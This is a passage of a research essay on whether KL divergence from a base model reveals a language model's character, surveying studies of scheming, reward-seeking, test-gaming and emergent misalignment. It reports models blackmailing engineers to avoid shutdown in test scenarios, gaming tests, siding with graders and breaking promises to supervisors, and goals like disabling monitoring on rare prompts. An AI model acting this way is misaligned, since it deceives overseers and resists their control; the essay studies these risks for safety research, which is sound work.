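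Because the formula averages exp(r/β) rather than the reward r, rare responses with high rewards count heavily. Suppose an honest solution earns a reward of 0.5 and a trick that fools the tests earns 1. The gaming character always uses the trick, and the aligned character initially uses it 1% of the time. At β = 0.1, the final odds are about 5 to 3 in favour of the aligned character, but training has also raised that character's use of the trick to 60%. The model as a whole therefore uses the trick 75% of the time, even though the odds favour the aligned character.

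This derivation treats each prompt separately, but the persona account assumes that one Assistant answers them all. Suppose the model must give each character the same weight on every prompt. The two characters write identically on 99% of prompts, and on the other 1% their responses are easy to tell apart and the gaming character earns 0.5 more reward. Raising its weight then adds only a hundredth as much average reward as it would if the characters differed this way on every prompt. It also adds only a hundredth as much KL, because there is no divergence where the two write alike. At β = 0.1 the odds against the gaming character therefore still fall to 2 to 3, and they apply to every prompt, including the 99% on which the characters write identically.

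### Prompts that training never samples

Two characters with different goals may behave differently only in situations that developers rarely or never sample. Suppose a fine-tuned model differs from its base model only on one prompt in a million, such as one that gives it a real opportunity to disable its monitoring, and the KL on that prompt is 10 nats. The average KL is then 0.00001 nats, and at β = 0.1 the average penalty is a millionth of a point of reward.

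A random sample of 100,000 prompts would have about a 10% chance of including at least one such prompt. For those prompts alone to raise the average KL to 0.1 nats, the KL on them would have to average 100,000 nats. But a service that answers ten million prompts a day would receive about ten of them daily.

A low KL on rare prompts can be a bad sign, because training may have left the base model's behaviour unchanged there. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why earlier Claude models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. They attribute this largely to gaps in safety training, which consisted mostly of chats without tools. They think a model in an unfamiliar scenario treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and falls back on expectations from pretraining about how an AI would behave. Claude Sonnet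 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They did not measure KL, but if they are right, the model may have been close to its base model on the prompts where it behaved worst.

They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measured how often it misbehaved in three scenarios, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

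| Additional training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI also explains its values | 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Chats advising users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two datasets gave about the same result on these scenarios, but the model trained on advice did better on a separate, broader automated audit. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that training on scenarios close to the test had suppressed the measured misbehaviour without reducing misalignment on held-out audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. How broadly a change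 in behaviour generalises evidently depends on the training data, and KL measured on the test scenarios would not measure this.

How a model generalises from its fine-tuning examples depends partly on its earlier training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing their intended behaviour before the usual alignment fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on.

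### Selection by behaviour and implicit priors

If reward doesn't distinguish between two motives, something else must determine which one the model learns. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) describes two factors that combine much like a Bayesian update. The first is selection, in which a cognitive pattern (a computation that influences a model's actions) gains influence if the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. The second is "implicit priors", which cover everything else that makes one pattern more likely than another.

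Several motives could produce the most strongly selected behaviour. One is a desire for reward, or for something closely tied to it. Another is a long-term goal that makes reward useful because reward leads to deployment. A third is a patchwork of narrower drives, such as passing tests and pleasing users, that together earn as much reward. When breaking the rules earns more reward than following them, the motive that developers intended earns less than these others, and the difference is the reward gap in the posterior formula.

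Mallen and Shlegeris think training may leave a model with a motive other than the best-rewarded one. Models finish training without trying many tricks that would have been rewarded, so their behaviour stays closer to the pretrained model's. Mallen and Shlegeris compare predicting a model's motives to sampling from a posterior distribution, in which a less rewarded motive can still be likely.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) gives a reason why the implicit prior might favour models that want reward for itself over schemers, which pursue it as a means to another goal. A schemer needs extra machinery to check whether pursuing reward still serves its real goal. If the answer is always yes during training, that machinery never changes the model's behaviour and may disappear. Redwood Research also notes that developers can help a model with aligned motives earn close to the maximum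 reward, for example by changing the training instructions to permit whatever the reward favours, which removes the conflict between obeying and scoring well.

Mallen and Shlegeris also suggest measuring a pattern's influence by removing it from the network and computing the KL between the model's action probabilities with and without it. This would measure how much the behaviour depends on that pattern, instead of how far the model is from its base. It could mislead if either of two patterns were enough to produce the same behaviour, because removing only one might then change nothing.

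Critics have questioned how much selection by behaviour explains. One commenter said the framework leaves out reflection, in which a capable AI reasons about what it wants. Another argued that developers already shape motives directly, by training on text about the character they want, and that this fits poorly into the framework. One of the post's authors replied that the framework covers any process that selects patterns, including training on text that the language model generated itself. This makes the framework more general, but using it to make predictions then requires knowing how each process selects patterns.

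Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that training may depend too heavily on the order of events. If a model gets caught using a trick early in training, it may never try a subtler version that would have been rewarded. Knowing which motive gets the most reward would then do little to help predict the result.

### Near goals, simple goals and numerous goals

Carlsmith examines what might favour a scheming goal even if other goals could earn as much reward. In one argument, a model may have a goal that earns slightly less than the maximum reward by the time it understands its own training. Gradient descent, which adjusts the network's weights in small steps, will then tend to move the model to the nearest goal that earns the maximum. A very wide range of long-term goals would motivate good performance in training, so one of them may be close to the model's current goal. For instance, a goal of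 getting gold coins during the current task might become a goal of getting them for all time.

Carlsmith raises two objections to this argument. The first is that gradient descent needs each small step to improve the reward, and a half-formed plan to scheme may not improve it. The second is that earlier training has already brought the model close to the rewarded goal. For example, if its goal is round gold objects and the reward is for gold coins, a small correction would be enough.

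The reply is that scheming goals are more numerous. If a town has ten Mexican restaurants and a hundred Chinese ones, the nearest restaurant is probably Chinese, even if a typical Mexican one is no farther away. Carlsmith adds that this argument is weaker if all the Chinese restaurants are in one neighbourhood. Scheming goals may be clustered similarly, since a model with short-term goals would have to start caring about what happens after the current task to reach any of them.

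"Nearest" here means easiest for gradient descent to reach, not smallest in KL. Moving a model from wanting coins now to wanting them for all time could require many weight changes but add no KL on any training prompt.

Another argument is that training may favor simple goals, and that a wider range of goals is compatible with scheming, including simpler ones. Carlsmith doubts that this advantage is large. If a model with a trillion parameters uses 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes up a millionth of its capacity. Any capable model needs such concepts to understand the world, so a simpler goal could only simplify how the model connects a concept to its motives. Some goals might still be simpler to connect than others, which Carlsmith considers the strongest form of the argument. But a schemer also has to reason about when to behave well, and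 Carlsmith guesses that this extra work outweighs any gain in simplicity.

The counting argument does not depend on the path training takes. Its premise is that many more possible schemers than non-schemers would earn a high reward, and its conclusion is that, without further information, one should expect a schemer. Carlsmith objects that people build cars even though most arrangements of car parts are not cars. Even if there were 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every non-scheming goal, 100 training steps that each halved the possibilities could overcome those odds. The odds amount to about 69 nats, so in the posterior formula a reward advantage of 0.5 for the non-schemers would cancel them at a β of about 0.007.

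Carlsmith therefore relies more on a vaguer version of the argument, in which a model could become a schemer in many ways, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it.

A character's prior weight in a base model, however, depends on how well that character predicts text, not on how many goals are possible. A million goals that no author ever wrote about may have very little weight in total. A commenter on Mallen and Shlegeris's post objected that counting arguments are invalid unless they start from the prior of neural networks. Carlsmith discusses evidence for such a prior from Mingard and co-authors, who found that, in some settings, gradient descent behaves much like drawing random network parameters until the network fits the training data. But that prior covers networks before any training, and KL from a pretrained model does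 not measure it.

### Whether pretraining favours benign characters

A more hopeful view is that honest helpers should greatly outnumber plotters among the characters in a base model that would give a good answer. Most people who wrote helpful answers in the training text did so for ordinary reasons, and few were secretly waiting for a chance to seize power. The prior odds of 100 to 1 in the example above are a guess of this kind. Mallen and Shlegeris also allow that intended motives could have a high prior, because a written description of the intended character makes them salient to a model that has learned to imitate people.

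Stories about AIs differ from records of helpful people because machines that deceive their makers are common in science fiction. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that Claude learned some of its expectations from such stories, so a prompt that tells the model it is an AI could make a deceptive character more likely.

Developers can respond by adding different text to the training data. In one experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on fictional stories about AIs that behave well, and then on a generic set of chats. The model misbehaved less in blackmail and other test scenarios, even though the stories did not concern them. A larger dataset that combined stories with documents about Claude's intended character lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning.

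OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results. Training on documents about misaligned AIs made a model less aligned in settings similar to the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after further training taught the model to reason. In more realistic chat and agent tests, it made little difference whether the documents described aligned or misaligned AIs. OpenAI describes these findings as early and remains interested in other versions of the method.

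The two teams used different documents, models and tests, so their results do not directly contradict each other. If OpenAI's result is typical, bad examples in pretraining data may matter less than people fear, but good ones would also provide less protection.

### How far strong training overrides the prior

In the posterior formula, a small enough β overcomes any prior odds, provided that the gaming character earns more and its prior weight is not zero. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a similar rule for single training steps, without assuming that training reaches an optimum. Let s be a score for some trait of a response, and let ω be the factor by which a training step multiplies that response's probability. Then

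change in the average of s = Cov( ω, s )

The right side is a covariance, which is positive when responses with more of the trait also gain more probability. This formula is part of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average level of a trait. A trait can spread because it occurs alongside rewarded behavior, even if the trait itself isn't rewarded, but only if some responses show it.

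Soubki and colleagues tested the rule on a small Qwen model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions containing a hint from the user. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When at least half the hints in training were correct, the trained model followed almost every wrong hint in the tests. When a hint is correct, calculating the answer and copying the hint produce the same response, and training strengthened the copying.

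Some theoretical work suggests that variety in training can also overcome a low prior. In the toy model of *Physics of RL* (2026), an AI can approach each task either by reasoning about how to earn reward or by using skills specific to that task. If reasoning about reward helps from the start and carries over well between tasks, training on enough different tasks can make it the dominant approach, even if its starting probability is very low. The post notes that its assumptions may be unrealistic. One commenter objected that it ignores how hard each skill is to learn, which could favour either approach. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common, which could help researchers test what have so far been mostly qualitative arguments.

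*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. A model whose goal is to please its grader and one whose goal is to do the task can behave identically while being graded, so the researchers changed the models' beliefs about the grader. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented documents in which graders reward one way of writing a loop in Python and users prefer another, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If each copy writes the loop its supposed grader rewards, the difference between them measures how much the model favours the grader over the user.

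They applied this test to checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The later checkpoints sided with the grader more often, even against the stated wishes of users or developers. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the model's preference between them stayed near zero. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. The late checkpoint's choice to keep or break its promise depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded than the early checkpoint's choice did.

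As a check, the researchers tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flawed rewards. Its preference for the grader on one coding feature was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

These results suggest that reinforcement learning can strengthen a motive well beyond its level at the start of the run. They don't show that o3 had a hidden long-term goal, because the test doesn't distinguish seeking reward for its own sake from seeking it for some further purpose.

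The effect may also depend on the training run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried and failed to replicate it with OLMo-3 checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. If the prediction about variety is right, less varied training could explain the difference, but neither study tested that.

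## Experiments that compare KL with other measures of character change

Emergent misalignment is a better test of KL as a measure of character than a model with a hidden goal, whose character nobody can check. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples visibly changes how a model treats people on unrelated subjects, so researchers can see whether KL reflects the change and whether limiting KL prevents it.

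Betley and co-authors discovered the effect in 2025 by fine-tuning models on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The models then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code, as Nadaf recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). They gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48. Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers presented the same flawed code as material for a security course. This fits the persona account, since a course author has an innocent reason to write flawed code.

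Later studies mostly use the same scoring method, in which a second language model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above about 50 for coherence, a threshold that excludes gibberish.

### A KL penalty on the training examples

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, looked for defences that a company could use when customers fine-tune its models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four datasets of subtly harmful answers, which covered code, law, medicine and security. One defence added a KL penalty to ordinary supervised training:

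loss = cross-entropy + λ · KL

The cross-entropy is the usual loss for predicting the next token. The KL compares the trained model's next-token predictions with the original model's at each position in the training examples. Because the text comes from the dataset, this is not the sequence-level KL. The original model is instruction-tuned, so this is not the KL from a base model either.

They tried five values of λ, with one training run for each value and dataset. The table averages their results over the four datasets.

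| λ | Misaligned answers, general questions | Incoherent answers, general questions | Harmful answers, trained subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| 0.01 | 14.9% | 6.5% | 36.2% |
| 0.03 | 10.7% | 3.7% | 34.4% |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 1.2% | 19.3% |
| 0.3 | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| 1 | under 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.3% |

A weak penalty (λ = 0.03) reduced misaligned answers to general questions by 43%, but harmful answers on the trained subject by only 4%. A penalty strong enough to eliminate nearly all the broad misalignment also prevented most of the learning.

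The same penalty could block a harmless change more thoroughly than a harmful one. Kaczér and colleagues devised a set of algebra exercises, OpSwap, in which the operators trade meanings. If plus means times, then 4 + 2 equals 8. Fine-tuning without the penalty raised accuracy on these exercises from at most 1% to between 30% and 38%. With a penalty of λ = 0.1, accuracy stayed at 1% or below. On the harmful datasets, this penalty prevented less than half of the harmful answers. Writing 8 where the original model gives 6 a very high probability adds a lot of KL, though the change has nothing to do with how the model treats people.

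The model still learned at least one unfamiliar task under the penalty. The original model never answered questions about Faroese passages exactly right, but accuracy after training reached 42% without the penalty and 45% with it. The answers are extracts from the passage, so copying them may not require tokens to which the original model gave very low probability, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

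Kaczér and colleagues also cite a finding by Soligo and co-authors that the protection is fragile. A little further training without the penalty made misalignment spread again. The penalty had stopped the model from taking on a bad character, but had not made it much harder for later training to produce one.

### A KL penalty on separate prompts

Penalising KL on the training examples works against the training. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues let the model change freely on its task and penalised divergence only on a separate set of alignment examples.

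In their first experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice. To test whether a developer can contain a learned behaviour, they wanted the model to give bad medical advice but behave well on everything else. The alignment data was about 300 examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

They compared the KL penalty with six other methods:

- mixing the alignment examples into the training data, with or without extra weight;
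- keeping the model's internal states on those examples close to the original ones;
- removing the part of each update that pointed along the gradient for the alignment examples;
- training with DPO on pairs of aligned and misaligned answers;
- Safe LoRA and O-LoRA, two methods that restrict which changes to the weights are possible.

The KL penalty and DPO best combined learning the task with behaving well elsewhere. Mixing in the same examples without extra weight slightly reduced general alignment.

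A commenter was surprised by the gap between mixing and KL, since training on text that the original model wrote should have much the same effect as penalising divergence on that text. The difference is likely that ordinary training raises the probability of the token in the example, even where the original model preferred another, whereas a KL penalty keeps the probabilities of all tokens close to their original values. If the examples came from another source, training on them also moves the model away from the original.

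The second experiment tested sycophancy, meaning the habit of confirming whatever a user says. Azarbal and colleagues trained a small Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. In some examples, a user proposed an answer, which was always right, and asked for confirmation. The model became better at arithmetic but also more willing to confirm wrong answers, even about capital cities and medicine. The alignment data were examples of an assistant correcting false claims about capitals. The KL penalty again looked promising, but removing part of each update did best. Results varied widely across six training runs, so the ranking is uncertain.

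Alignment examples prevented sycophancy on questions about greatest common divisors only when the examples were also about greatest common divisors. In a toy version of the problem, a model learned to assign colours to points, with a rule that depended on a trigger word from one of seven categories. The researchers then trained the model to reverse the rule for words about positive emotions, and accuracy on all the other categories fell from 100% to zero. Adding one trigger word from another category to the training data usually restored the rule for little more than that word. The rule was hardest to restore for words about negative emotions, which are close in meaning to the retrained words. The toy experiment did not use a KL penalty, but a penalty applied to the wrong prompts could easily fail in the same way.

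A calculation with the two-outcome bound shows why the choice of prompts matters for measuring character as well as for protecting it. Suppose two fine-tuned models both give harmful answers to 50% of medical questions, up from 1% for the reference model. One otherwise behaves normally, while the other also gives misaligned answers to 20% of general questions, up from 0.1%.

| Prompts used to measure KL | Model with narrow change | Model with broad change |
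|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | at least 1.61 nats | at least 1.61 nats |
| General questions | can be zero | at least 0.88 nats |

Two fine-tuned models can have the same KL from the base model on medical questions even though one has changed only its medical advice and the other has become broadly malicious. Measuring KL only on the medical training data would not reveal this difference.

### Whether KL registers a change of speaker

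One explanation for emergent misalignment implies that it should barely affect KL. Much of what comes next in a text depends on grammar and subject matter, which are the same whoever is writing. Nadaf hypothesizes that a persona direction "changes who is speaking, not what comes next". If so, a model's weights should be able to move far in some directions, changing its character, while its predictions and therefore its KL hardly change. A KL penalty would do little to stop training from drifting in such a direction.

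Nadaf tested this on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, using three published versions that other researchers had made broadly misaligned by fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. Nadaf extracted eight shared directions from the weight changes in these versions, moved the original model's weights by various distances ε along each one, and measured the KL between the original and altered predictions on 64 passages of 512 tokens. For small movements,

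KL ≈ c · ε^b

where c and b are constants. An ordinary direction has b = 2, so doubling the distance quadruples the KL. A flat direction has a larger b, which means that KL stays near zero for longer. The persona directions had a b of 2.001, and random directions of the same number and size had 2.002. When Nadaf gave the fitting procedure an artificial curve with b = 4, it returned 4.00, so it could have detected a flat direction of that kind.

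The persona directions were unusually stiff, where stiffness is the constant c that determines how quickly KL grows with distance. Summed over the eight directions, their stiffness was 6.92 times that of the random directions. On average, moving the weights a given distance along a persona direction therefore produces about seven times as much KL as moving them along a random one, and reaches a given KL in only 38% of the distance. The stiffest persona direction was about 21 times as stiff as the least stiff one, which was still stiffer than the least stiff random direction.

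In this model, therefore, KL reflects movement along directions linked to misalignment, but not whether the model moves towards misalignment or away from it. When KL grows with the square of the distance, small steps of equal size either way have nearly the same KL.

The comparison is also per unit of movement in the weights, not per unit of change in character. A direction could be stiff because it changes the model's predictions in many ways, only some of which concern character. Nadaf did not measure directions from harmless fine-tuning, which might be just as stiff. The result comes from one model with 14 billion parameters. Nadaf measured KL from an instruction-tuned reference, so the result does not show how much KL separates a character from the base model.

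Evidence from more models comes from Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*. They gave 25 open-weight models the same message three times, marked as the model's own, as a user's or as a system message. For a small difference δ between a model's last-layer internal states in two of these cases, the KL between its next-token predictions is approximately

KL ≈ ½ · δᵀFδ

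where F describes how strongly each direction of the internal state affects the predictions. In 13 of the models, the internal states set the model's own message apart from the other two versions. Across all 25, the more a model set its own message apart internally, the more its next-token predictions also differed for that message, with a rank correlation of 0.94.

So changing the speaker changes what a model predicts next, at least when the model represents the change internally. But a label in a chat is much simpler than a character. The experiment varied who had supposedly written the message but not what that speaker wanted.

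### Removing and adding a persona inside the model

Nadaf also looked for the persona in the model's internal states. The original model wrote a response under a neutral prompt, then read it twice, once after a prompt describing a dangerously reckless writer and once after one describing a carefully cautious writer. Because the response was the same, the difference in internal states reflected the description of the writer. Nadaf repeated this with 12 pairs of descriptions in each of four subjects and kept the four main directions of difference for each subject. The subspaces for different subjects overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would.

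These directions affected behaviour. After ordinary fine-tuning on harmful data, the model gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time. When Nadaf removed the persona directions from the internal states throughout fine-tuning, the rate was 0.0%, whereas removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, raised the rate from zero to 45.4%, and at least 98% of the answers remained coherent.

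This is stronger evidence about character than a KL figure, because the intervention changes a specific part of the model and the predicted behaviour follows. But the intervention also stopped the fine-tuned model from giving the harmful advice it had been trained to give, and its score on that task fell from 0.902 to zero. Nadaf notes that the intervention may have removed the model's ability to represent a bad character at all. When Nadaf removed the directions only after fine-tuning, misalignment fell by just 36%, so a finished model's misalignment may also depend on something outside them.

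Nadaf did not compare this method with a KL penalty. The sevenfold stiffness applies to directions in the weights, not to these directions, and nobody has measured how closely the two sets correspond.

### Persona vectors

Persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and co-authors introduced in 2025, measure a named trait in a similar way. Kaczér and colleagues built one for "evil" by having a model answer questions under an evil system prompt and under a helpful one. They kept the answers that a judge found suitably evil or helpful, averaged the model's internal states over each group, and subtracted the helpful average from the evil one. The position of a model's internal states along this vector measures the trait.

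Unlike KL, the reading has a sign, so it distinguishes a more evil model from a less evil one. It also differs from KL in covering only the trait someone chose to look for, so a model that had become lazy or switched to Finnish might have the same reading as before.

Kaczér and colleagues compared persona vectors with KL as defences. They added the evil vector to the model's internal states during training, which reduces how strongly training pushes the weights in that direction. The table compares the results with those of other defences, again averaged over the four harmful datasets for the 7-billion-parameter model.

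| Defence | Misaligned answers, general questions | Harmful answers, trained subject |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.1 | 1.6% | 19.2% |
| Evil persona vector | 0.8% | 22.8% |
| Penalty on all changes in internal states | 18.8% | 36.0% |
| Selected safe examples, 5% extra data | 1.0% | 36.3% |

The persona vector did slightly better than KL on both counts and did not prevent the model from learning the altered algebra. But in a reinforcement learning test on school mathematics, it did stop the model from learning. A 3-billion-parameter model improved from 66% to 91% without a defence and to 88% with a KL penalty. It stayed at 66% with a weak evil persona vector and fell to 38% with a strong one.

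The penalty on all changes in internal states had almost no effect, although it applied to every fifth layer. Evidently, a measure is not better than KL just because it is internal. The coefficient may also have been too small, since none of the five values tested made much difference.

The most successful defence used log-probabilities, as KL does, but compared the aligned and misaligned characters directly. Kaczér and colleagues searched ordinary instruction examples for answers that were much less probable under deliberately misaligned models than under the aligned one. They discarded refusals and mixed the best examples into the training data. This prevented about 95% of the broad misalignment without reducing how much the model learned about the subject it was trained on. Measuring KL from the reference model cannot find such examples, because it does not specify which other character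 to look for.

These experiments test persona vectors as a way to influence training, not to measure its result. Kaczér and colleagues did not check whether a model's position along the evil vector predicts misalignment better than KL does. Nadaf also cites a finding by Chen and co-authors that penalising movement along a trait's direction can fail, because training can produce the trait through other directions. A measurement along the penalised direction would then show little change while the behaviour got worse.

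### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* measures how closely a model resembles its default character, rather than measuring one trait. The researchers prompted three models to play 275 roles and averaged their internal states in each role. They defined the axis as the average for the default Assistant minus the average over all roles.

To test whether a model's position on the axis predicts harmful answers, the researchers gave the model a role and an unrelated question, recorded its position, and then asked it a harmful question. The further the first answer was from the Assistant's end of the axis, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Position therefore accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful answers.

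The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant on the axis, but the demon gave harmful answers more often. The axis has the same weakness as KL, since it measures how far the model has moved from a reference character and not what the model has become. The experiment did not compare the axis with KL.

The axis is useful for detecting drift within a conversation. When the researchers kept the internal states from moving too far from the Assistant's end, harmful answers to role-play jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. Steering base versions of Gemma and Llama along the same axis, towards the Assistant's end, made them describe themselves more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful people. This supports the view that post-training built the Assistant partly out of human characters that the base model already had.

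### Moral questionnaires

Researchers can also use KL to compare models' answers to questions chosen to reveal character. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) asked four large models to answer 30 questions about morality while playing each of 100 personas. The models answered every question ten times in each role, on a scale from 0 to 5. Costa and Vicente then pooled each model's roughly 30,000 ratings and computed the KL from the original models' distributions to the fine-tuned ones.

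| Comparison with the original models | Average KL in bits | In nats |
|---|---|---|
| Original models, including each with itself | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Models fine-tuned on secure code | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Models fine-tuned on insecure code | 2.03 | 1.41 |

In each model family, fine-tuning on insecure code produced 3.0 to 5.2 times as much KL as fine-tuning on secure code. This is the most favourable result for KL among these experiments, because KL separated a harmful change from a closely matched harmless one. Costa and Vicente measured KL on prompts designed to elicit moral judgements, not on ordinary responses, where changes in wording could have obscured the difference.

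Costa and Vicente point out that KL measures the size of a shift but not its direction. The ratings themselves show that the models became more extreme. GPT-4o gave a rating of 0 or 5 in 19% of its answers originally, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. Pooling the ratings also discards who gave which answer, so the KL would be zero if a nun and a gangster exchanged all their answers.

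Costa and Vicente therefore used two other measures. Differences between the personas' average answers grew by 70% after training on insecure code. The consistency of each persona's repeated answers fell by 75%, but it also fell by 60% after training on secure code, which means fine-tuning in general causes much of the drop. They also found that, after one model was trained on insecure code, its internal states for 1,000 personas varied along fewer directions in the layers near the output.

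They argue that harmful fine-tuning both makes the Assistant resemble a darker character and damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct, which they call persona-model collapse. Their evidence is that the original models' ratings for care and fairness fell when they played an openly toxic persona, while most of the insecure models, answering without a role, still rated both highly. If this is right, some of the KL in emergent misalignment comes from characters becoming cruder and less stable. This is closer to refinement than to selection, because the original model need not contain any character that behaves that way.

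### From the trained subject to other subjects

A different approach is to measure how far a behaviour spreads. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five instruction-tuned models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers on one subject and then tested them on others. They varied settings such as the learning rate, the amount of data and the length of training. For each pair of subjects, the results followed approximately

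Φ⁻¹(p_other) = α + β · Φ⁻¹(p_trained)

where p_trained and p_other are the shares of answers that show the behaviour on the trained subject and on the other subject. The function Φ⁻¹, called the probit, converts a percentage into a position on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The slope β describes how quickly the behaviour spreads as the model learns it. With an intercept of −1 and a slope of 0.6, for instance, a model that gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions would give them to 16% of questions on the other subject. At 84% on medical questions, the figure would be 34%.

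One line fitted all five models fairly well, with an R² of about 0.9 or more for 14 pairs of subjects. Predictions for a model left out of the fit were more accurate for sycophancy (median R² of 0.94) than for unsafe answers (0.67).

Common ways of restraining fine-tuning barely changed the slope. Mukherjee and colleagues tried weight decay, which keeps weights small, and LoRA, which restricts updates to a few directions. Both reduced the spread mostly because the model learned less. Updating only the last three layers worked better for unsafe answers. When they trained on medical advice and tested on home repairs, the slope was 0.37 for the last three layers and 0.63 for the first three. Two models can therefore give bad medical advice equally often but differ in how often they give bad advice on other subjects.

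Mukherjee and colleagues did not measure KL, and their main experiments did not include a KL penalty, but the earlier results suggest that a penalty might change the line. In the medical runs of Kaczér and colleagues, raising the penalty weight λ from zero to 0.03 left harmful answers on the trained subject at about 52%, while misaligned answers to general questions fell from 20% to 10%. The comparison is not clean, because the penalised model also gave fewer incoherent medical answers, and the harmful share of its coherent ones fell from 76% to 66%. Each figure also comes from a single run. A proper test would plot models trained with several KL penalties against the lines of Mukherjee and colleagues.

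### Two characters that behave alike

None of these experiments included an aligned character and a training-gaming character that behave identically on the sampled prompts. The measures based on behaviour could not distinguish the two. If both give the same answers to a questionnaire, the KL between their ratings is zero, and if both behave well on every subject tested, they occupy the same point on the plot of Mukherjee and colleagues. Soft-prompt distance has the same limitation, because it measures how easily an input can produce a given behaviour.

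Measures of internal states might do better. In Nadaf's procedure, the model's internal states differed between a reckless and a cautious writer even though the words were identical. Under the formula that Li and colleagues use, internal states can also differ without changing the next-token predictions, if they differ in directions to which those predictions are insensitive.

However, Nadaf's prompts stated which kind of writer the model was reading, and no prompt would state a hidden goal. Persona vectors, similarly, come from answers that a judge could already tell apart, so a character that imitates the Assistant perfectly might produce the same reading as the Assistant. Researchers could test this by training pairs of models with known but different goals until their answers to a broad set of prompts were indistinguishable, and then checking which internal readings still differed.
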